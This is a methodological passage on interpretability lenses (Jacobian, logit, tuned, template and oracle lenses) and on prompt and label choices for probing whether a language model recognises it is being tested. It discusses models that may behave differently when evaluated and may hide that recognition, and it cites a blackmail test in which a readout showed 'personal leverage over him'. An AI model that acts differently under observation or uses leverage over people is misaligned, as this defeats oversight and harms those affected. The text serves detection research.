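Apart from the final normalization, $u_k \cdot h_{\text{final}}$ is the logit of token $k$. The J-lens vector $v_k$ is therefore a concept gradient with a single logit as its target, averaged over contexts. To read an activation $h$, a researcher computes

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

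and lists the tokens with the highest scores, or looks up the score of one chosen word.

Leaving the normalization out of the average changes the result somewhat. An average of true logit gradients would give less weight to contexts with large final activations and would ignore changes that only lengthen the final activation.

Because the target is a logit, its gradient has no factor of $1 - p_k$, and contexts where the model was confident keep their weight in the average. Part of a logit's gradient raises every token's logit equally. This part doesn't affect the ranking of tokens, but it does affect the score of "test" on its own. Subtracting another label's vector removes it, so $v_{\text{test}} - v_{\text{real}}$ is the averaged gradient of the log-odds, up to normalization.

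Computing the full matrix takes one backward pass per text for each number in the residual stream. With 4,096 numbers and 1,000 texts, that is about 4 million passes, though a researcher can batch them and has to run them only once per model. Comparing only "test" with "real" takes 1,000 passes, because backpropagating from $(u_{\text{test}} - u_{\text{real}}) \cdot h_{\text{final}}$, summed over positions, gives the difference vector directly for all layers at once.

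### What averaging keeps and what it cancels

The gradient in one context is the average gradient plus a deviation specific to that context. Averaging over enough varied texts largely cancels these deviations, leaving the direction that tends to make the model produce the word. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) consider this averaging central to the method because it separates content that the model is ready to report from content that happens to influence one output.

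An invented example shows what can go wrong. Each activation has two numbers.

| Context (invented) | Gradient of the logit of "test" |
|---|---|
| A story about a school exam | (0.4, 0) |
| "Before the release, run the ..." | (0.5, 0.9) |
| "This system is live, so it is not a ..." | (0.6, −0.9) |
| Average | (0.5, 0) |

The second number has the strongest effect on "test" in two of the three contexts, but its average effect is zero, the same as for a number that no later layer uses. This is appropriate if the number encodes something local, such as whether the sentence is about released software. But if it encodes recognition of an evaluation, which makes the model more likely to write "test" in some contexts and less likely in others, averaging hides something important.

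An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that directions can change sign like this. They gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the country or a country the sentence was *not* about. Across 63 items, removing the J-lens vector for the implied concept from the earlier middle layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the concept, but made the model about five times as likely to say it when told to avoid it. Perturbing the direction of another concept by the same amount had a much smaller effect. So when the model was told to avoid "France", the "France" direction had been helping to keep the word out of the answer. The same might happen in a model that recognizes a test and has some reason not to mention it.

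Researchers can easily check for cancellation while computing the average by recording the cosine between each context's gradient and the average, and the share of contexts in which that cosine is positive. If the share is near one half, researchers can infer little from the average about any particular conversation.

Averaging also discards information about how the current conversation uses a concept. A J-lens score combines the current activation with a gradient from other texts, so it can be high for a concept that has no effect on what the model is doing now. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with eight short passages in various languages, each followed by one of four kinds of task. The name of the passage's language appeared in the readouts at similar rates for all four kinds. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model, it named the wrong language, and it answered "Victor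 Hugo" when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. Similarly, finding "test" in a readout at the audit log would not show whether the model's decision about the log depends on that concept.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Two older methods also turn middle-layer activations into ranked lists of words. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly, which amounts to replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix. This works if the middle layers encode words in the same coordinates as the last layer, which is only approximately true, and less so for earlier layers. The tuned lens trains a matrix and a constant vector for each layer to match the model's final output distribution. Training therefore favors using anything in the activation that helps predict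 the output, whether or not the later layers use it.

The difference is clearest when the model has to work out something it doesn't write down. In one example, the model had to identify a planet as Mars before it could answer a question about the planet's color. From the early middle layers upwards, the J-lens readout went from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only meaningless fragments further down. The tuned lens gave "red" almost from the start and ranked "Mars" lower.

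Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew which unstated word the model should compute. The J-lens recovered these words best on every set, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on two sets where the next token was just a period or a line break. On two-hop questions, which require one unstated intermediate step, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the logit lens or tuned lens direction.

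The ranking of the lenses depends heavily on the task, and it reverses when the task is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens does this best, as its training would suggest, and the J-lens does it worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network.

None of the three gives readable output in roughly the first third of the layers. It isn't known whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the averaged Jacobian fits them badly.

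### Swapping one concept for another

The researchers tested whether J-lens vectors matter to the model's reasoning by exchanging them. For a source word $s$ and a target word $t$, they put the two vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and computed the activation's coordinates $c = V^\dagger h$, where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse. These coordinates state how much of each vector is needed to reproduce the part of $h$ that lies in the plane of the two. The patched activation is

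$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two coordinates. If $c$ were (3, 0.5), to use invented numbers, it would become (0.5, 3). Everything outside the plane stays as it was.

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have 8 legs. When the researchers swapped the concept "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the top answer changed to 6. They repeated this with 50 two-hop prompts, replacing the correct intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The answer that fit the new concept became the model's top output in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

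Swapping the intermediate took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the "ant" vector already contains some "6", so that the swap inserts the answer directly. If that were the case, both swaps should work at the same depth.

An arithmetic example supports this without using J-lens vectors to intervene. Opus 4.5 had to compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. On a scale where the last layer is 100, "21" reached the top of the readout around layer 71 and "42" around layer 79, while "49" reached the top only in the last few layers. The researchers then changed each intermediate value by adding a difference-of-means vector at one layer at a time. Changing the 21 altered the answer only around layer 71, and changing the 42 only around layer 79, which matches the depths where the readout had placed them.

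Swaps are less reliable when the same pair of vectors has to work in many different questions. The researchers chose four items from each of four categories (countries, months, animals and number words) and wrote four questions for each category, such as the capital, language and continent of a country. Each question allowed 12 swaps, for a total of 192. The answer changed to the right one for the swapped-in item in 76 of them, or 40%, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

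At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries worked, but none of the 48 between number words did. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens vector before the intervention. The model may do arithmetic on small numbers outside the directions that the lens can find, or it may represent those numbers along directions that don't match the vectors for "three" or "seven". So in the accounting case, a failed swap from "test" to "real" would be weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept of a test. The researcher should first check how strongly "test" was present along its vector.

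### Splitting a concept vector and clamping part of it

A successful swap shows that J-lens vectors can affect an answer, but other directions that encode the same concept might work just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues obtained concept vectors without the lens and split each one into two parts.

In the experiment on verbal report, each concept vector was the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about {concept}", minus the mean activation for 100 other concepts. The vector's J-space component was the combination of 16 J-lens vectors, with no negative weights, that came closest to it. This component accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance.

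The model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping along the J-space components put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping along the remainders and 88% for swapping the plain J-lens vectors.

The researchers gave every perturbation the same length. A component with 6 to 7% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so equalizing the lengths enlarges it roughly fourfold relative to the remainder. The result shows that the J-space directions are far more effective per unit of length, but not that the component would determine the answer as often at its natural size.

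They also ran a similar test on two-hop questions. Each concept vector was the mean activation over prompts that implied the same intermediate through different cues and asked different things about it, minus the mean over all intermediates. They used 25 J-lens vectors this time, and the J-space component accounted for about 10 to 15% of the variance. Across 90 prompts, swapping this component changed the answer to the intended one in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder still did so in 28%.

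This result for the remainder has two possible explanations. Later layers might use the remainder directly, or they might recompute the concept from it and write it back into the J-space, which would then produce the answer. The researchers use a clamp to distinguish between these. They first run the model normally and record how strongly the activations point along the relevant J-lens vectors. They then swap the remainder and run the model again, resetting those J-lens coordinates to the recorded values at every layer and position. This prevents the concept from getting back into the J-space, so any effect that is left must have taken another route.

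| What the researchers swapped | Report: new item in the top five | Two-hop: intended answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

The drop from 28% to 6% is good evidence that most of the remainder's influence passes through directions the lens can find. However, the clamp uses values recorded in a run with the original concept, so besides blocking this route, it keeps supplying "China" to the later layers while the rest of the activation points to "France". Some of the drop may come from this conflict.

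The split also isn't unique, because there are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, so many combinations can approximate the same activation. The researchers estimate that about 25 vectors are typically active at once in the middle layers, but Dehaene and colleagues point out that several of these may be facets of one idea.

### How much of the result is built in

A J-lens vector is constructed to be a direction that makes the model more likely to write a certain word, so we would expect swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" to change which sport the model names. The verbal report experiments therefore partly test whether the averaged gradient still works in a new context, and the 59% and 5% figures are weak evidence that the model has a special set of reportable representations.

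The two-hop results are less circular. Swapping "spider" and "ant" changes the number of legs the model gives, and the definition of the "ant" vector doesn't require it to make "6" more likely. The experiment with four questions per category gives stronger evidence of the same kind, because one swap from France to China has to change the capital, the language and the continent at once.

The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, while sparing those for words the model was about to write. Removing them over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but had almost no effect on multiple-choice knowledge questions or sentiment classification. So the vectors contribute to some kinds of reasoning even when they don't correspond to likely next words.

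This selectivity also limits the lens's usefulness for safety work. Like the adjective in the earlier example, the width of a line of text can guide what the model writes without showing up in the readouts. A well-practiced habit of behaving differently in tests could do the same. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens would catch every such case.

### Replications and the effect of word frequency

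Most of these results come from Claude models, whose weights are not public. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, in a commentary published alongside one by Dehaene and colleagues. This makes it less likely that the findings depend on something specific to Claude or to Anthropic's code.

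In an informal replication on GPT-2, the logit lens instead beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The replication's use of 30 sequences to fit the lens, instead of 1,000, probably doesn't explain the difference. Fitting on 150 sequences hardly changed the result, and on Sonnet 4.5 the J-lens beat both alternatives when fitted on only 10.

The choice of score explains more. The replication mainly tested how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token, and Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens is worst at this. It didn't look for unstated intermediate words or try any swaps. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is closer to what the averaging is meant to capture, so the result counts against assuming that the lens works on every model. Earlier research found that the logit lens works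 unusually well on GPT-2.

Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence when fitting the lens improved the typical rank of the correct token in GPT-2's early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, still far worse than the logit lens. On Sonnet 4.5, leaving out the first few positions made no meaningful difference. Anyone who fits the lens to a new model should try it on prompts with known intermediates before interpreting a readout about tests.

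Word frequency may also affect the GPT-2 results. The model's last step adds a fixed amount to each token's score, and this amount correlated with the logarithm of the token's frequency (0.66). Common words can therefore rank highly whatever the activation contains. When the replication kept only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$, the J-lens appeared to do better at 7 of 11 layers, but its top-ranked token was always one of only nine tokens, all of them filler. Subtracting the fixed amount made the results for both lenses much worse but did not change which lens did better.

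A fixed preference for common words would be the same in every context, so it can't explain a readout that changes with the context. In one comparison, a user mentions taking either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and adds that the pain is gone. At the word "is", the readout contained "safe" for the ordinary dose, and "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the overdose. The equivalent test for the accounting conversation is to compare the score of "test" with and without the passage on the audit log, rather than rely on its rank in a single readout.

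Gurnee and colleagues tried several variants of their method on Sonnet 4.5. They stopped the backward pass at the last layer or the one before it, held the attention weights fixed, counted only effects at the same position or only effects at later ones, and replaced the mean over texts with the median. The results were broadly similar. Stopping one layer early and taking the mean recovered slightly more intermediates, and this combination is the default for Sonnet 4.5. Holding the attention weights fixed could make the resulting directions more effective in interventions.

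### What the average estimates

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, ask what kind of quantity an averaged Jacobian is. Their answer starts from a different way of getting a linear map. Let $y$ be the average of the final activations at the current and later positions. The linear map that predicts $y$ from the current activation $h$ with the smallest squared error is

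$$W^* = \text{Cov}(y, h)\, \text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

This map comes from correlations, and nobody has to differentiate anything to compute it. If $y = f(h)$ for a smooth function $f$, integration by parts connects it to the Jacobian:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\, \nabla \log p(h)^\top\big],$$

where $p$ is the probability density of the activations. When the activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the gradient of $\log p$ is $-\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)$. Putting this in turns the right-hand side into exactly $W^*$. Under these conditions, a J-lens readout is the best linear estimate of what the model's final activations will look like on average over the rest of the text.

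The conditions don't hold exactly. Yan and colleagues derive one error term for activations that aren't Gaussian and another for the curvature of $f$, and report that in Qwen3-8B both shrink as the chosen layer gets closer to the output. They suggest that the larger errors in early layers explain why readouts from those layers make no sense.

For the averaged Jacobian to match the best linear predictor, the later activations must also depend on $h$ alone. In a transformer, they depend on other positions too, and these are correlated with $h$. For example, the passage on the audit log affects the activation at the end of the conversation, but later tokens can also attend to the passage directly. The best linear predictor includes the effects of both routes, while the Jacobian includes only the effect that passes through the activation. This probably helps explain why the tuned lens, which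 is fitted to correlations, skips to the answer when the J-lens doesn't. The averaged Jacobian is therefore better understood as an average causal effect than as a prediction.

Yan and colleagues also measured which pairs of positions contribute most to the average, using the squared size of each pair's Jacobian. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. In many of these, the source and target positions were the same or close together. The others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones.

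The lens covers a shorter stretch of the future than its definition suggests. In a text of 128 tokens, only 128 of the 8,256 pairs of positions, or 1.6%, pair a position with itself. But the lens averages the Jacobians themselves, so pairs with large Jacobians dominate the result. If "test" appears in a readout, the model may be about to write "test", for instance because the text is about software.

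The experiments on unstated intermediates show that the lens detects more than upcoming words, since the model never wrote "spider". To check a particular case, a researcher can fit one lens to effects at the same position and another to effects at later positions only. If "test" ranks highly only in the same-position lens, it more likely reflects an upcoming word than a lasting assessment.

Yan and colleagues found that the lens recovered intermediate concepts better when they kept only the 10 to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians. They also tried to separate short-range prediction from concept readout by masking the diagonal, but the two strengthened or weakened together. They describe the work as unfinished, and no version of the lens yet isolates concepts from upcoming words.

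### Concepts without a single token

The J-lens has one vector per vocabulary token, so it has no single vector for a word or phrase that takes several tokens to write. "Prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and "blackmail" as "black". Someone who already suspects blackmail will recognize the fragment, but could also read too much into it. Averaging the scores of a word's fragments didn't help. A list of words also doesn't show how they relate. For example, "test", "log" and "disable" could describe a test of whether the model disables the log, or a request to disable the log of a test.

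Differentiating the probability of a longer phrase is awkward, because the model has to produce the first token before the probability of the second is defined. Gurnee and colleagues avoid this with what they call a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of the passages for a word $w$ to get $\mu_w$, and computed

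$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over all the passages and $\lambda$ is a small constant that stabilizes the inverse. This is a difference-of-means vector, adjusted for how widely activations vary in each direction. The identity that relates average gradients to correlations provides the justification: under its assumptions, $t_w$ points in about the same direction as the averaged gradient of the probability of writing $w$ next.

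On two-hop questions whose intermediate answer was one to four tokens long, the J-lens did well with single tokens but got much worse as the length increased, in both readouts and swaps. The template lens performed about equally well at every length. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not produce this change.

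The template lens lacks the causal basis of the J-lens because it is built from the contexts in which a word is about to appear, not from the effect of changing an activation. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips to the answer in early layers. A few words appear near the top of its readouts for no apparent reason, and the researchers filter them out. Adding a new word takes a few hundred forward passes, and someone has to think of the word in advance.

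An extension called the oracle lens removes the fixed vocabulary. One trained model turns phrases into template vectors, and a second learns to propose phrases whose vectors sum as closely as possible to the activation. On Haiku 4.5, the proposed phrases accounted for 31% of the activations' variance on average, after rescaling to equalize the variance across directions. At most positions the phrases resembled upcoming text, but at line breaks and the ends of messages they were often comments on the situation. In the transcript of a test where the model could blackmail an executive, one phrase was "personal leverage over him".

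Phrases like this are easier to interpret than fragments, but they come from a trained model that can produce fluent text whether or not the activation supports it. The researchers think this risk is lower than with similar methods because they freeze the first model before training the second. Confirming a phrase like "they are testing me" in the accounting conversation would still require an intervention, such as swapping its template for that of an ordinary bookkeeping task and observing what the model does with the audit log.

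## Choosing prompts and labels

After choosing a target and a way to average, a researcher also has to choose what to ask the model and which words to count as its answer. Several of these choices can reverse the sign of a result.

"Label" has two meanings in this work. Label tokens are the output words, such as "Yes" and "No", whose probability the researcher differentiates to get a concept gradient. Class labels sort example conversations into groups, such as tests and ordinary use, so that the researcher can build a steering vector from the difference between the groups' mean activations.

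### Label tokens

Most vocabularies have separate tokens for "Yes", "yes", and "Yes" with a leading space. Which one the model uses depends on the characters just before the answer. It usually uses the plain word after a line break and the spaced one after "Answer:". In an invented example, the spaced "Yes" has a probability of 0.30 and the spaced "No" 0.60, while the plain "Yes" has 0.002 and the plain "No" 0.001. The spaced tokens give log-odds of −0.69 and the plain ones +0.69, so picking the wrong pair reverses the conclusion. The plain pair's total probability of only 0.003 is a warning sign, and printing the most likely tokens at the answer position will reveal the mistake.

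It is safer to group the variants. Let $P_Y$ be the total probability of all the ways of writing "Yes" and $P_N$ the total for "No". The gradient of the grouped log-odds is

$$\nabla \log \frac{P_Y}{P_N} = \sum_{k \in Y} \frac{p_k}{P_Y} \nabla z_k - \sum_{k \in N} \frac{p_k}{P_N} \nabla z_k.$$

Each variant counts in proportion to its share of its group, so a rare variant has little effect. In the example, the grouped log-odds are −0.69, the same as for the spaced tokens.

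Grouping synonyms is riskier because words with similar meanings have different other uses. If the labels name the concept itself and "audit" is grouped with "test", "audit" would be likely in the accounting case simply because the conversation mentions an audit log. "Test" has the same problem in any conversation about software. The score then follows the topic of the conversation, and the highest-scoring conversations differ from one synonym to another. Researchers should therefore compute the gradient for each synonym separately before combining any of them.

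Using only one name can also undercount successes. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tested language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one setting, the trained models named the exact hidden word in 35% of cases, but gave either the word or a close associate in 51%. Counting only exact matches would have missed almost a third of these successes. Another language model judged which answers were close enough, so the looser count may include some lucky guesses.

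If a name takes several tokens to write, its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Longer names therefore tend to score lower in every conversation, whatever the activations contain. A yes/no question avoids the problem because the answer is a single token however long the concept's name is. (The Jacobian lens needs its own solution, the template lens.)

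A model such as GPT-2 adds a fixed amount to a common word's logit. This amount cancels when researchers compare the log-odds in two conversations, and it does not affect the gradient of the log-odds because the derivative of a constant is zero. It does change the gradient of a log-probability, which depends on the probabilities themselves. Control labels, unrelated words of matching frequency, provide a baseline for the comparison.

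### Polarity and answer order

A model may lean towards "Yes" whatever the question. To measure this, the researcher can ask the opposite question after the same conversation. Suppose the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" are 1.4 for "Is this a test?" and 0.6 for "Is this real?" If "Yes" and "No" were the only possible answers, the model would say "Yes" with probability 0.80 to the first question and 0.65 to the second.

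The simplest explanation is that a concept term $c$ and a yes-bias $b$ add up:

$$c + b = 1.4, \qquad -c + b = 0.6.$$

Half the difference between the equations gives $c = 0.4$, and half their sum gives $b = 1.0$. The model leans towards "test", but most of the original 1.4 comes from its tendency to answer "Yes".

This calculation assumes that the two terms add up in log-odds, that the bias is the same for both questions, and that "test" and "real" are exact opposites. The second assumption is the most fragile. If the bias were 1.2 for the "test" question and 0.8 for the "real" question, the same answers would imply a concept term of only 0.2. The estimate is wrong by half the difference between the biases. The third assumption fails if the model treats the conversation as something else, such as a product demonstration, which would lower both values and look like a weaker yes-bias. Two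 answers aren't enough to detect any of these failures, because some values of the bias and $c$ will always fit them exactly. Repeating the calculation with other opposed pairs, such as "Is this a simulation?" and "Is this a live system?", will show whether $c$ stays about the same.

The same subtraction works for gradients:

$$g_c = \tfrac{1}{2}(g_{\text{test}} - g_{\text{real}}), \qquad g_b = \tfrac{1}{2}(g_{\text{test}} + g_{\text{real}}).$$

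For example, if $g_{\text{test}}$ is (0.5, 0.9) and $g_{\text{real}}$ is (−0.3, 0.9), the concept part is (0.4, 0) and the bias part is (0.1, 0.9). The second coordinate affects only the tendency to say "Yes", although it dominates both original gradients. The cosine between the gradients is a quick check for this bias. With no yes-bias it would be −1, because anything that makes "test" more likely would make "real" less likely by the same amount. Here it is 0.68, which suggests that both gradients mostly measure the tendency to say "Yes".

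The subtraction should use the gradient vectors, not their lengths. In this example the lengths are 1.03 and 0.95, and half their difference is 0.04, a tenth of the concept part's length. Both gradients should come from a position before the query, such as the last word of the conversation. The activation there is the same whichever question follows, so $g_c$ is the exact gradient of the corrected concept term at that activation. After the query the activations differ, so the subtraction combines gradients measured at two different points.

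Answer order needs a similar correction. In "Is this a test or real use?", the model may favor whichever option comes first or last. If the log-odds of "test" over "real" are $c + o$ in one order and $c - o$ in the other, averaging them removes the order effect $o$. With lettered options, the researcher should swap which meaning goes with "A". A model that chooses "A" both times is responding to the letter. Taking half the difference between the two gradients of the log-odds of "A" over "B" removes the letter preference and keeps the part that depends on meaning.

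### Templates

The rest of the wording around a question, called the template, can matter more than the question. Liu and Chu analyzed this using gradients. To first order, gradient length times the activation shift $\Delta h$ between two equivalent prompts limits the change in the answer's log-probability:

$$|\Delta \log p_k| \leq \|\nabla_h \log p_k\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|.$$

The 11 language models the researchers tested, with up to 4 billion parameters, moved equivalent prompts further apart during processing, so the limit stayed high. The researchers had expected a network to bring such prompts closer together, as an image classifier does with pictures of the same kind of object.

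They also combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets, and calculated how much of the variation in the answer's logit came from the templates and how much from the questions. Templates accounted for more than questions did in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. If the same is true of a concept probe, comparing two conversations under different templates would mostly measure the difference between the templates. But their result is for a single logit, which also changes when something raises every token's logit together, so part of the template effect might disappear from the log-odds.

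Typing errors usually shifted the activations most, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by replacing words with synonyms. Paraphrasing the query is therefore a weak test of robustness. Six rewordings of "Is this a test?" might give similar results, while deleting a line break gives a different one.

The product of gradient length and activation shift is a poor basis for choosing label tokens. When Liu and Chu replaced the answer letter with a random digit that was not among the options, the limit this product sets on the change in log-probability rose, but the actual change fell. A token's gradient can be long just because of the factor $1 - p_k$, which is largest for the tokens the model is least likely to write.

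Replacing one prompt's activation at a chosen layer with the activation from an equivalent prompt tests whether the shift in activations causes the difference in answers. In Qwen1.5-4B, this reduced the average difference in log-probability between prompts from 2.49 to 1.66 a quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 halfway, and to 0.73 at three quarters. Some difference remained each time, probably because later layers could still use information about the original wording from other positions. If so, a gradient at one position captures only part of the template's effect.

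### Token position

The position at which a researcher reads activations can affect whether a concept seems to be there. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tried to steer models towards 512 concepts, including fears, moods and academic specialties. For each concept, they took 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make it", and added an instruction to half of them, for instance to speak as someone who is afraid of marriage. They then extracted a vector that distinguished the activations for the two halves.

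Every prompt ended with the same four tokens from the chat template: a marker that opens the header of the model's turn, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. Because these tokens never change, their activations can differ between prompts only because of what attention brings from earlier in the prompt. The table gives the share of concepts, to the nearest percent, successfully steered in Llama-3.1-8B with vectors from each position. The last row uses whichever token attended most to the added instruction at each layer.

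| Position | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 75% | 77% | 46% | 36% | 73% | 61% |
| "assistant" | 9% | 7% | 25% | 14% | 79% | 27% |
| Closing marker | 10% | 20% | 63% | 55% | 99% | 49% |
| Line break | 12% | 23% | 33% | 34% | 97% | 40% |
| Chosen by attention | 73% | 78% | 63% | 79% | 99% | 78% |

An earlier study had used the closing marker throughout. At that position, about nine in ten fears seemed impossible to steer towards. Moving two tokens back made most of them steerable but made steering worse for moods. No single position was best for everything, and other ways of extracting the vector, including a difference of means, gave a similar pattern.

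Davarmanesh and colleagues then replaced the binary class labels, which marked whether each prompt contained the instruction, with the amount of attention from the chosen token to the instruction. These graded labels allow for the fact that an instruction to speak as someone who is afraid of snakes should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" more than the answer to "What color is the sky?" The new labels raised the success rate above 90%, and the complete method reached about 95%.

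Steering also worked much better in the layers where attention to the instruction was most often unusually high than in those where this happened least often. In the 8-billion-parameter model, steering all the layers worked best, so leaving some out could have made a concept look less steerable than it was.

Failing to steer a model towards "test" from one position is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Success after trying many positions is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the best of several noisy results tends to overestimate the true effect. Researchers who choose a position or layer by its performance should choose it on one set of conversations and report results from another.

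A gradient can also be close to zero because later layers don't use the chosen position. If the result depends on the position, it's best to report the values at each template token.

### When the prompt supplies the concept

The question "Is this a test?" contains the word "test", so the activations after it will encode that word whatever the conversation was about. A researcher who reads those activations with a direction for "test" may just be detecting the question. If so, the score will jump at the question even in conversations that clearly aren't tests. For comparison, the researcher can ask about something implausible. If "Is this a wedding?" raises the "wedding" score by as much, the rise in the "test" score is not evidence about the conversation.

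Reading the activation before the query avoids this problem. The researcher can also keep the query fixed and compare the conversation with and without the passage on the audit log, which cancels whatever the query contributes to both readings. But this doesn't cancel a judgment about the passage that the query prompted. To rule that out, the researcher needs a reading without the query, or with a neutral query such as "What kind of situation is this?"

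Directions built from example sentences can also depend on the sentence template. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with directions for objects such as knives and gasoline in models that control robots. It computed a separate direction from each family of templates, such as "move the knife to ..." and "pick up the knife and ...". Directions for the same concept under different templates were much more alike than directions for different concepts under the same template. When the directions were used to block unsafe actions, the attack success rate was 8.1% with one family of templates and 8.7% with the other.

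This is good evidence that the sentence pattern mattered little for blocking unsafe actions. But every sentence had to contain the exact noun, so the directions may be stable because they represent the word "knife". A harder test would describe a knife without naming it. Similarly, the accounting case could use conversations that give the model reasons to suspect a test but never use the word "test".

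The 16 pairs of prompts in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* have a similar limitation. The researchers matched the prompts in each pair for style, length and topic, which rules out several alternative explanations. But the evaluation version may explicitly mention a benchmark or test, and matching cannot then separate the model's recognition of an evaluation from its representation of those words.

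### Class labels: true answers or the model's answers

The class labels for a difference-of-means vector can come from the facts or from the model's answers. If the classes are tests and ordinary use, for example, labeling by the facts puts every actual test in the test group, including those the model misclassified as ordinary use. With labels from the model's answers, the test group contains every conversation the model classified as a test, whether or not it was one.

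Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, sorted arguments by the model's answers to study what the model itself took to be valid. They gave language models 1,280 short logical arguments and asked whether each was valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises. Half of the conclusions were true in the real world and half were false. Qwen2.5-32B, answering without written reasoning, correctly judged every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61% of the valid arguments with a false one.

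They built a validity vector by subtracting the mean activation for arguments the model called invalid from the mean for those it called valid, using the last token before the answer. They built a plausibility vector in the same way from the model's judgments of whether statements were true. Across the two main models and two ways of prompting, the cosine between the two vectors was between 0.48 and 0.64. The cosines between the validity vector and vectors from two unrelated yes-or-no tasks were between −0.17 and 0.13, so having two possible answers doesn't by itself explain the similarity. Adding the plausibility vector also changed the model's judgments of validity, which supports the claim that the concepts are entangled.

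But sorting arguments by the model's answers creates some of the similarity. When arguments are sorted by whether they are actually valid, half of those in each group have true conclusions. When they are sorted by Qwen2.5-32B's answers, its accuracy figures imply that about 69% of the arguments it called valid have true conclusions, compared with 35% of those it called invalid. The vector between these groups therefore reflects plausibility as well as judged validity. That is fine for describing what drives the model's answers, but it would be a mistake if the aim were to find where the model represents validity itself.

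In the accounting case, labelling conversations by whether they are actually tests could produce a direction for some property of test files that the model never connects with testing. If the labels come from the model's answers instead, the direction could represent being about to write "Yes". To avoid most of this second problem, researchers can ask the model "Is this a test?" in half of the conversations and "Is this real?" in the other half, then sort the conversations by what the answer means, so that each group contains both "Yes" and "No" answers.

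The most informative conversations are those where the model's answer is wrong, such as tests that it called real. A direction that scores these tests as high as other tests tracks a property of the tests, while one that scores them low tracks the model's answer. A single accuracy figure over all the conversations hides this difference, especially when the model is usually right.

The source of the conversations can also confound the labels. Many probes for evaluation awareness compare benchmark questions with real chats, which differ in format as well as purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates format from purpose by adding conversational prompts that serve as evaluations and real requests written like benchmark questions. If a direction distinguishes rigid templates from casual writing among prompts with the same purpose, it at least partly represents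 format.

### How far one framing can mislead

The words that frame a task as an evaluation or as real use can determine a probe's result, even when the task text is identical. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six framings that announced an evaluation and six that suggested ordinary deployment. He built a difference-of-means direction from each of the 36 pairs in each of ten models, then scored the directions on how well they separated 400 prompts labeled as testing or deployment.

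Two published studies disagreed about whether this score rises or falls as models get larger. Noël reproduced both conclusions with four sizes of Qwen2.5. Changing only the deployment framing moved the correlation between score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. Across all 36 pairs of evaluation and deployment framings, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative.

A correlation based on four models would normally deserve little trust, but chance in the choice of prompts doesn't explain why the framings disagree. When he split the scored prompts into two halves, each framing's trend agreed closely between the halves, with a reliability of 0.87. The models may still have represented being evaluated, but a single framing can't measure how that representation changes with model size.

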